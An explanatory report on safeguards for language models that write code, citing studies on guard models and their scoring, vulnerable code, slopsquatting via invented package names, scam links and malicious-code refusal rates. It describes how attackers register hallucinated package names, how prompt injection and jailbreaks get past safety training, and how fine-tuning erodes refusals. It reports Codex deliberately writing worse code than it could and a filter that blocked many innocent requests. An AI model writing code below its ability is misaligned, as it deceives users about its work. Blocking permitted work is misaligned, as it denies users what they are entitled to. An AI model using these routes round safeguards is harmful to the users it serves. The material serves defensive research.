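# Domain-specific safeguards for code-trained and text-trained language models

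## What are code-trained and text-trained models, and what counts as a safeguard?

A domain-specific safeguard is a measure that reduces the harm a language model can do in one field, such as programming, medicine or genetics. The safeguards most people have encountered are general ones, built for everyday conversation. Harm there mostly takes the form of recognisable words, such as threats, slurs or instructions for a crime. It is harder to recognise in source code and DNA sequences. For example, a script that encrypts every file on a hospital's network may look much like ordinary backup software. Researchers and companies have therefore built safeguards for single fields, but how much better these work than general ones is an open question.

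### How a language model learns from its data

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually followed slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned spelling, grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments are structured, because all of these help with prediction. The procedure is the same whatever the tokens represent.

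A text-trained model is trained mainly on ordinary written language. A code-trained model is either trained mainly on source code or fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

OpenAI made Codex, a version of which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, by fine-tuning GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes this work and includes an early discussion of the hazards of such models. OpenAI collected 159 GB of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, trained the models on 100 billion tokens, and tested them on 164 small programming problems written by hand. With one attempt at each problem, the largest Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, which is half the size of the largest Codex and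 had 8% GitHub code in its general training data, solved 11.4%, so even a small share of code made a visible difference.

Chen and colleagues were surprised that starting from a model already trained on English text sped up Codex's training but did not make it better at programming. They suspect that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training no longer affected final performance.

### Code-trained is now a matter of degree

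Some early models were trained only on code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) contrasts CodeParrot, which was trained on 180 GB of Python, with GPT-J, which was trained on both prose and several programming languages. Most models since then have been trained on a mixture of text and code, in varying proportions.

General-purpose models are at the low end of the range for code as a share of training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5.93 trillion training tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages and 6.89% from GitHub code. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives code shares for the first training stage of two comparable models, 6.1% for Marin and 12.0% for SmolLM3.

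Models specialized for coding are trained on a larger share of code, but still on a great deal of prose. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the software company JetBrains built for programmers. Its training ran in three phases, with code making up 23%, then 42%, then 59% of the data. Because the first phase was by far the longest, code made up only about a third of the total. The team also cut some documents into three pieces and trained the model to supply the middle one, since a programmer's cursor usually has code on both sides. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for coding agents, reports a rise in the share of code from 40% to 70%.

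Specialising in code seems to do little harm to a model's general ability. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares a coding model with its general-purpose counterpart. The two score about the same on tests of general knowledge, and the coding model does better at competition mathematics.

The leading commercial models of 2026 are also trained on a mixture of code and text. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists source code alongside web pages and reference works in a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists software code with prose and mathematics. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*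 (2026) includes code in the text used to train the Gemini 3 Pro family. None of the three companies discloses what share of its training data is code. Because these models don't fit neatly into either category, their developers match safeguards to the request.

Models trained on biological sequences are a separate class. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a model from the research organisation Arc Institute, was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. These came from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The model's tokens are nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. Users prompt such a model with DNA rather than words, so a guard that looks for harmful words won't work.

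The separation between code-trained and text-trained models has exceptions and may not last. *TheBioCollection* (2026) surveys a growing group of research models that handle molecules, proteins and DNA through a shared language interface, and *BioMatrix* (2026) presents one that handles molecules, proteins and ordinary language together. OpenAI and Anthropic declare no training data other than text, images, audio and video for their commercial models, so any genetic sequences in that data were presumably included as text.

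### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful output less likely or less damaging. Developers can apply safeguards to five things: the training data, the model's trained behavior, the incoming request, the outgoing response, and access to the model.

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report doing to remove illegal or unsafe material. Doing this well takes some knowledge of the field. *Olmo 3* reports that a filter for removing personal information from a collection of PDFs had to recognise the type of document, because a name beside an employer is normal on a conference paper but a reason for deletion on a bank statement. The filter removed 4.9% of the documents. The drawback of filtering before training is that correcting a mistake can mean training the model again.

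Safety training changes how a model responds after it has learned to predict text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *POLY-GUARD* that jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around this training, still succeed, and that each policy change requires retraining a large model. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) add in *ExpGuard* that collecting the human judgements is expensive.

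Both groups favour adding a guard model, a separate model that classifies a request or a response as safe or unsafe. Classifying requests is a different task from classifying responses, because a model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question or refuse a harmful one, and the refusal doesn't need to be blocked.

A safeguard can check a code response without using a language model. Static analysis searches a program for flaws without running it. Dynamic testing runs the program in an isolated environment to see what it does. These tools can look for malicious code, which is written to do harm (ransomware, for example), and for vulnerable code, which has a legitimate purpose but contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

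Access rules are the last kind of safeguard. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is offered without the relevant blocks to a small number of trusted partners.

Where a safeguard is applied also determines whether it still works after a developer publishes a model's parameters. The effects of data filtering and safety training remain in the published parameters, although further training can weaken them. A guard model is separate from the main model, so anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the guard.

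### How a guard model works

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, shows the design in its simplest form. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took a general language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to classify conversations. Each time the guard runs, it receives four things:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with plain descriptions of what is and is not acceptable in each
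- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply
- the conversation
- the format for the answer

The guard outputs the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, and it returns the number for criminal planning.

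Llama Guard is a language model, so its label comes from the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word. An operator can use that probability as a score and block anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones.

Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses to train and evaluate the guard. The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The prompts were unevenly distributed, with 3,915 about criminal planning and 89 about self-harm. None of the categories is specifically about software. A request for ransomware might count as criminal planning, but a login page with a security hole does not fit any of them.

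An operator can edit the list of categories, and Inan and colleagues trained the guard to handle such edits. In some training examples, they deleted the categories that the conversation violated and changed the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe". A guard that had only memorised that talk of guns is bad would get these examples wrong, so it had to learn to use the list. They report success with new lists and no further training, and also with two to four sample conversations for each category. These results don't show whether a written category is enough in a field that was rare in the guard's training data.

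### What "domain-matched" can mean

A domain-matched safeguard has training data, rules or a checking method designed for one field. A safeguard can have any one of these without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

A safeguard can be domain-specific in its training data but hardly at all in its rules. Choi and colleagues built a guard for finance, medicine and law, and about a third of its training examples come from those three fields. One of their test cases is a request for methods to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a cut in an asset's assessed value to allow for risk, so hiding one misrepresents what the asset is worth. A guard trained only on the everyday meaning of the word is likely to let the request through. However, Choi and colleagues' guard uses the same list of 13 harm categories for all its fields.

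Different fields can have different rules for harms with the same name. Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation means different things on social media and in a personnel department. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 official policy documents in eight fields, including finance, education and code generation. A guard with an editable list, like Llama Guard, can use such rules without any training in the field.

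Code can be checked by running it, whereas text such as legal advice cannot. Chen and colleagues considered grading Codex by BLEU, a measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, but found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They instead ran each program against unit tests, which check that a given input produces the right output, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Because untested code can do damage, they used a sandbox that shielded the host machine and restricted network connections. They were measuring competence, but dynamic testing for safety also relies on running code to reveal behaviour that a reader may miss.

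### How to score a guard

Suppose a guard flags 80 of the 100 harmful requests in a test set and 10 of the 100 harmless ones. Four figures describe the result.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches: 80 out of 100, or 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 out of 90, or 0.89.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags by mistake: 10 out of 100, or 0.10.
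- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.84.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a guard cannot make up for dismal recall with perfect precision.

F1 does much less to expose a guard that flags too much. A guard that flags every item, without distinguishing between them, has a recall of 1.00 and, on this test set, a precision of 0.50. Its F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 1.00 ÷ 1.50, or about 0.67.

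| Guard | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard above | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Flags half, at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Catches half, no mistakes | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

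The second and fourth guards have the same F1 but behave very differently. One would make a chatbot unusable, while the other would miss half the harmful content but bother nobody. An F1 near 0.67 on a balanced test set (67 in papers that score out of 100) therefore means little without the recall and false positive rate. Kang and colleagues use all three measures on a balanced test set.

The 0.67 baseline holds only when half the items are harmful. If a fraction *p* of the items is harmful, flagging everything yields an F1 of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which falls to 0.02 when one item in a hundred is harmful. Real traffic is mostly harmless, which lowers F1 for good guards too. If the first guard in the table receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 0.89 to 0.07 and its F1 from 0.84 to 0.14, although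 its recall and false positive rate are unchanged.

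## Which harms come from code models and not from text models?

Text does harm through its readers. A threat frightens the person who reads it, and bad medical advice does harm only when somebody follows it. Code can do harm when it runs, even if nobody has read it. A flaw in a booking system can expose the records of thousands of customers who have never seen the code and don't know that a model wrote it. Often the programmer hasn't read much of it either, because coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, can turn a short description into thousands of lines.

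These harms depend on the type of output rather than the type of model. Any model that writes code can cause them, including a text-trained model that saw only a little code in training. A code-trained model can also write an abusive sentence in a code comment.

### The hazard analysis of Codex

Chen and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these harms when they introduced Codex. They covered the risks of programmers relying on such a model, including insecure code, bias, copyright problems, effects on jobs and energy use. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) later described the fuller framework, which also measures how complex a specification a model can carry out compared with a human programmer.

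In their 2021 analysis, Chen and colleagues expected Codex to continue bad code with more bad code, even where it could do better, because it had learned to predict the next token. To test this, they placed three solved examples before each new programming problem. The solutions were either all correct or each contained a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

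"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct examples. The researchers call this a failure of alignment, meaning that the model can do what the user wants but does something else. Buggy examples might instead throw the model off because they look unusual, but the researchers think this is unlikely because GitHub is full of code with small mistakes. If they are right, making a model more capable will not by itself make its code safer.

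In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested security directly by collecting about 30,000 code samples in which Codex set up encryption. They counted only settings that experts agree are insecure, such as keys that are too short. Codex models of every size frequently produced such settings, with no clear improvement over a tenfold range of sizes. Chen and colleagues asked for a larger study that covered the most common kinds of flaw.

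### Vulnerable code for innocent users

That study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), appeared within weeks. It tested GitHub Copilot on weaknesses from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs in which the obvious next lines could contain a flaw. One example is a half-written login page. If the code puts whatever the visitor types straight into a database query, an attacker can type database commands instead of a name, an attack called SQL injection.

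Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each scenario, an unfinished program. Pearce and colleagues checked the completions with a static analysis tool where they could and by hand where they could not. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. They attribute this to the many flaws in public code, which mean that the most likely completion is not necessarily the best. The 40% figure does not measure how often Copilot's code is vulnerable in everyday programming, because every scenario invited a particular mistake. They also did not check whether the programs worked.

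People make these mistakes too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot situations where human developers had once introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, though less consistently than a human would. Using an assistant may also give people misplaced confidence in their code. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, people who worked with an AI assistant wrote markedly less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

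Later tests check function and security together, because a program that does nothing would pass a test of security alone. In BaxBench, a 2025 test, models write the server side of web applications. The programs that work correctly are then attacked, and around half of them turn out to be exploitable.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the most demanding measurement so far, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents from 2026 on 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked the agents to write the missing code at three scales: a function, a file or a larger part of the codebase. The instructions describe what the software must do but never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether a real attack on it succeeds.

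The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%, and the other five did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. The best agent avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three scales. These results suggest that working code is weak evidence of secure code. They don't show that three quarters of ordinary code is insecure, because the tasks, as with Copilot, were chosen to be hard. Wu and colleagues used situations where human programmers had already made mistakes, and for most of the set they favoured those with the largest fixes and code bases.

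In one example, the agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded archives of data files. It read the surrounding code, wrote 207 lines and tested them with 33 checks of its own, fixing a problem with corrupt archives in the process. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the file reader's default setting, which creates any kind of program object named in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the reader's safe setting and passed.

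How often the agents avoided a flaw depended heavily on its type:

- **Memory errors**, such as writing past the end of a reserved block: working and secure in 34.3% of attempts.
- **Server-side request forgery**, where an attacker makes a server contact addresses it should not: 2.4%.
- **Information exposure**, where a program reveals data it should withhold: 0.7%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that competent programmers routinely check memory limits, but that knowing which data to withhold depends on a policy nobody wrote down. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by about one point. Scores for information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom, so the lack of a request for secure code does not fully explain the agents' failures.

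Some of these flaws come directly from training data. Security experts on the team read 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 copied the original code even more closely. Some of its attempts also failed because of Anthropic's own content filter, so its score measures the model and the filter together. Kimi-K3 instead treated the instructions as complete and left out any defence they did not mention. Wu and colleagues think that training agents to pass tests may be partly to blame.

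Surrounding code also affects what an agent writes, much as it did for Codex. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares agents working alone with agents working beside insecure applications unrelated to the task. The agents' rate of secure code fell by an average of 3.4% when those applications were present. In a second test, all five agents wrote much less secure code when similar code elsewhere in the same project was insecure.

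Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 380,800 programs from 32 models against functional and security tests, covering three releases from each of seven model families. In every family, the newest release wrote more secure working code than the oldest. But every family still produced code that worked and was insecure, and some of the newest commercial models made memory and arithmetic errors that their predecessors had avoided.

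### Invented package names

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent package names, just as they invent book titles or court cases. A reader who looks for an invented book will not find it, but an invented package name is part of an installation command, and anyone with an email address can register that name.

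An attacker can ask a popular model coding questions, note which of the packages it suggests don't exist, and upload malicious packages under those names. A programmer who later gets the same suggestion and follows it installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models create this opportunity by naming packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked the packages named in them against the registries. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were of nonexistent packages, with 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

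An attacker needs an invented name that will come up again, so Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 of the prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not help, which suggests that many of these names are the models' most likely answers rather than random errors.

The cause in the training data is harder to identify. Spracklen and colleagues expected deleted packages to explain many of the invented names, since the models would have seen them in old code, but they made up only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had used in the wrong language. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real Python package name, so most were not misspellings. All the models did worse on recent topics, which appeared little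 or not at all in their training data.

Newer open models invent package names less often than older ones, while newer commercial models do so about as often as before. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among them, was no longer an outlier. All five had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries' rules block some of them.

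When Churilov checked the registries in November 2026, 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered in about six months. One of the 25 had carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to stop attackers from using them. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used to publish malware.

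There is some evidence that people would install such a package. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a non-existent package called "huggingface-cli" and published a harmless one under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, though the count does not show how many came from people following a model's advice. Researchers have since used names invented by models to attack popular AI assistants and run code on users' machines, according to Kovacs's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026).

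Looking up each package name in the registry catches only names that nobody has registered, which would at worst cause an error message. If an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the package appears genuine.

### Links to scam sites

In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency on the trading site pump.fun. The site had no official API, and scammers had set up fake ones, which they documented on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites where developers look for help. ChatGPT wrote a script that sent his wallet's private key to one of the fake APIs. The script had errors, and he needed several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT to get it to run. Within 30 minutes he had lost about $2,500.

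Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, set out to learn whether this was a freak event. (They are a different group from the Codex team.) Their method works backwards from known scams:

1. Start with two public lists of scam addresses and keep the 28,570 pages that are still online and readable.
2. Have a language model read the visible text of each page and write programming requests that the page might appear to serve.
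3. Give the requests to the models under test and extract every web address from the code they write.
4. Check the addresses with three services that detect malicious sites.
5. Have people read the requests that produced a malicious address and discard any that a developer would not plausibly make.

On average, 4.24% of the programs written by four 2024 models contained a malicious web address. The rate for everyday requests is surely lower, because every request in this test was based on a scam page. The models had no search tool, so the addresses came from their parameters, which shows that they had learned them from the web during training.

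The team then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce a malicious address and tried them on seven models from 2025. The share of requests that led to a malicious address was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 12.9%, and highest for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, at 47.3%. This is a stress test, and 342 of the requests name a scam site. Those requests do not explain the result, since the rates without them are 13.8% and 48.8%.

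General guard models caught few of the malicious programs. One from Nvidia, running in its NeMo Guardrails software, blocked none of the requests and flagged at most 0.7% of the malicious programs from any model. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Llama Guard 3, a successor to the guard described earlier, flagged 291, or 8.43%. These guards classify text by its subject, and here the text is an ordinary trading script with one bad address in it, with no wording that shows who owns the site.

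When Chen, Saba and colleagues told a GPT-4o agent with web search to check the safety of every address in its code, its malicious rate fell from 50.04% to 29.41%, which is still high. They recommend the simpler measure of extracting the addresses and looking them up in a database of malicious sites before the user sees the code. They used the same method to find the problem. But these databases lag behind scammers, and the experiment turned up 62 domains that a major blocklist lacked and later added.

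### Secrets, copied code and biased logic

For three further harms the figures are older and thinner, and most come from the Codex analysis.

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in code that they publish. A model trained on that code can repeat them to a stranger. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and they regard any secret in a public repository as already compromised. That is reasonable security advice, but a model may make an old secret easier to find. Text-trained models can repeat personal details from their training data in the same way, so only the kind of secret is specific to code.

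Copied code can hurt the programmer who wrote the original and a company that unknowingly ships it in breach of the code's licence. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which fewer than 0.1% of short completions matched training code, and the matches were mostly common expressions. Copying may be more common when a model writes whole files, since the 2026 agents recreated known projects from memory. However, a request to rebuild part of a public project makes recall more likely than most requests do.

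A biased function for classifying people sorts everyone whose record passes through the program, by a rule they cannot see, whereas a prejudiced sentence reaches only those who read it. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex the first line of a function for classifying people by gender, the completions often assumed two categories. For race, some completions offered only "white", "black" and "none". In a few cases, Codex finished a function that classified people by age and then suggested, unprompted, one that classified them by emotion.

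Codex's comments also showed the same bias as GPT-3's text, with the words "terrorist" and "violent" appearing more often near "Islam" than near other religions. Chen and colleagues guessed that such text does less harm on average in a programming tool, because people use the tool for narrower purposes, but that the worst cases are about as bad.

### Malicious code

In all the cases so far the user meant no harm, but a user who asks for malicious code wants to cause damage. Such requests resemble the criminal requests that text-trained models receive, except that the user wants a program instead of instructions.

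In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write parts of them, including a function that encrypts every file in a folder. They concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to making malware, but they expected stronger models to do so. By August 2026, Amazon was warning that generative AI helped North Korean hackers disguise malware inside trusted software packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

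Training on code does not seem to make a model reliably better at recognising harmful programming requests. *Code Red!* (2025) classifies these requests and tests models using that classification. Larger models were generally less harmful, but code-specific models were not consistently safer than general-purpose ones. The wording of a malicious request may at least reveal its purpose, which gives a safeguard something to detect and the model a chance to refuse.

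### Code harms beside text harms

The table sets the harms of code beside three typical harms of text.

| Harm | Who is hurt | Must the user intend harm? | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse (text) | The person it targets | Usually | A guard model that reads the text |
| Self-harm advice (text) | The user | No | A guard model that reads the request and the reply |
| False claims (text) | Anyone who relies on them | No | Comparison with reliable sources |
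| Vulnerable code | Users and owners of the software | No, though an attacker must exploit the flaw | Static analysis, or a trial attack on the running program |
| Invented package name | Whoever installs it, then users of the software | No, though an attacker must register the name | A registry lookup, plus the package's age and reputation |
| Scam link | Whoever runs the code | No, though a scammer must have planted the link | A database of malicious addresses |
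| Memorised secret | The owner of the secret | No | A search for text in the form of a password or key |
| Copied licensed code | The original author and whoever ships the copy | No | Comparison with public code |
| Biased logic | The people the program classifies | No | Tests with varied personal records, and human review |
| Malicious code | The attacker's victims | Yes | A check of the request and the code, or a run in isolation |

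Code and text models can both cause harm that nobody intended, so intent alone does not separate them. A text model can give a distressed user dangerous advice or tell a curious one something false. Self-harm advice and most abuse are recognisable from their words. False claims come closest to the harms of code, because a false sentence may look just like a true one. The evidence that code is vulnerable, a package name is unsafe or a link is a scam lies outside the text, in what the program does under attack, the history of the registry entry, or who controls the website.

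A filter that checks requests for bad intent cannot find a flaw in the answer to an innocent request, so it can prevent such flaws only by refusing more requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of malicious addresses in the *Scam2Prompt* stress test largely because its content filter stopped 40% of the requests, including 380 of the 1,035 that named no scam site. GPT-5's filter stopped fewer than 2%. Of the programs the models completed, 22% of Gemini's and 25% of GPT-5's contained a malicious address, and Chen, Saba and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

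## Does training in one domain change how safely a model behaves in others?

Request filters and the model's own refusals are both barriers against malicious code. Developers teach refusals mostly with examples in ordinary language, in which someone asks for help with a crime and the model declines. From these examples, a model may learn what harm is, or only how harmful requests usually sound. The difference matters when a request contains part of a program instead of a sentence, and when a hospital or security company takes a model that refuses well and trains it further on its own material.

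### Refusals in text and in code

In *RMCBench* (2024), Chen, Ning and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4 and two code-trained models, on 473 requests for malicious code. Of these, 282 describe the program in words, and the other 191 supply malicious code from GitHub for the model to complete or translate into another programming language. The models refused 40.36% of the requests in words but only 11.52% of those that contained code. All eleven refused less often when the request contained code, and GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.90% to 8.90%.

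GPT-4 also sorted the 5,203 answers. The researchers checked 269 of its labels by hand and disagreed with 32. GPT-4 had counted only five of those 32 answers as refusals, so the refusal rates are fairly reliable.

Chen, Ning and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. The examples developers use to teach refusals are almost all natural language and lack malicious code, so models have little chance to learn what it looks like. They also found that refusals were most common, at 60.80%, when the request named the attack outright, which fits this explanation.

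The comparison is imperfect, though, because writing a program from a description and translating an existing one are different tasks, and the task alone affects how often models refuse. The models refused 15.36% of the requests to complete code and 7.29% of the requests to translate it. In the completion task, the missing code averaged only 3.8 lines, and the researchers counted any completion as a failure, even when the new lines were harmless. They also argue that longer inputs weaken refusals, but their percentages for the different lengths add up to 100, so the figures seem to show how the refusals were distributed across lengths, not how likely a refusal was at each length.

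In one model family, the code-trained version refused fewer requests. Llama-2-13B refused 48.84% of all the requests, more than any other model. CodeLlama-13B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens, 85% of them related to code, refused 30.66%. However, the code-trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B had the second-highest refusal rate overall, at 44.19%. The safety training that a developer adds after code training may well affect refusals more than the code training does.

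Ba, Li and Li (2026) found in *CIBER* that models refused attacks written as code more often than attacks written in plain language. They tested agents that run the code they write, using six models in two open-source programs, Open Interpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter. The 54,000 tests covered 25 risky operations. Refusal rates were low, partly because every test was a deliberate attack. An agent can apologise and run the code anyway, so the researchers also checked the sandbox for damage before they counted a refusal.

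| Benchmark | What the request contained | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench (2024) | A description in words | 40.36% |
| RMCBench (2024) | Malicious code to complete | 15.36% |
| RMCBench (2024) | Malicious code to translate | 7.29% |
| CIBER (2026) | An instruction in plain language | 11.1% |
| CIBER (2026) | Code described in words | 8.4% |
| CIBER (2026) | Actual code | 14.0% |

The reversal is probably due more to a filter than to the models. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden operations before running it, and its agents refused about 37.5% of the direct requests that contained code. Open Interpreter has no such filter. Averages from Ba and colleagues imply that its agents refused about 10% of direct requests in plain language and about 6% of those containing code. As in RMCBench, the refusal rate was lower for requests containing code. The two programs ran different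 models, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

The agents' resistance depended most on how openly destructive an operation looked. They resisted deleting files much more than reading sensitive ones, although both are file-system operations. Refusals learned in conversation seem to transfer to coding tasks, but mostly where the harm is easy to recognise.

### Refusals after specialised training

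Safety training and specialised training change the same parameters, so the later one can undo the earlier. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) suggests that this happens in medicine because fine-tuning on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions in that field. If the data contain thousands of answers and hardly any refusals, the model can become less likely to refuse, even though no single example is harmful.

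The largest recorded losses in safety come from fine-tuning on cybersecurity data. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 instruction-response pairs about subjects such as malware and phishing. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning with attacks based on the security organisation OWASP's list of ten risks, and used OpenAI models to score the results from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table gives the scores for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions in the input change what the model does.

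| Model | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Safety scores fell for every model in all ten categories after cybersecurity training. The models did learn the subject. Llama 3.1's score on a test of 10,000 cybersecurity questions rose from 71.25% to 88.50%. But it went from the best prompt injection score before the training to the worst afterwards, so its high initial score did not protect it.

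ElZemity and colleagues deliberately included attack techniques and malicious code in the training data, so these figures do not show that harmless data weaken refusals. They trained the models on the whole collection ten times over. They did not train a second set of models on the benign records alone, and they leave open how much each kind of record contributed.

Studies of medical models come closer to a fair test of whether training in one domain changes safety in others. Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,800 requests for *MedSafetyBench* that violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as a request to cover up a diagnostic error in a patient's record. They gave half of these and 330 general harmful requests to six medical models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The medical models'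 average scores ranged from 1.78 to 3.78 on the general requests and from 1.36 to 2.98 on the medical ones. Safety-trained general models scored lower on both.

The models these six were built from had no safety training either, so this result doesn't show a loss of safety. *MedRiskEval* (2025) notes two weaknesses in the test set: it takes only a doctor's perspective, and it includes some unrealistic requests.

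Han and colleagues made medical models safer by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Medalpaca-7b, for example, had invented a successful trial of an Alzheimer's drug on request, but declined after the training. The models kept their medical knowledge. Training on 900 medical refusals improved safety more than training on 900 general ones, but each kind also reduced compliance with harmful requests of the other kind. Combining the two sets worked best, though this may be partly because the combined set was twice as large.

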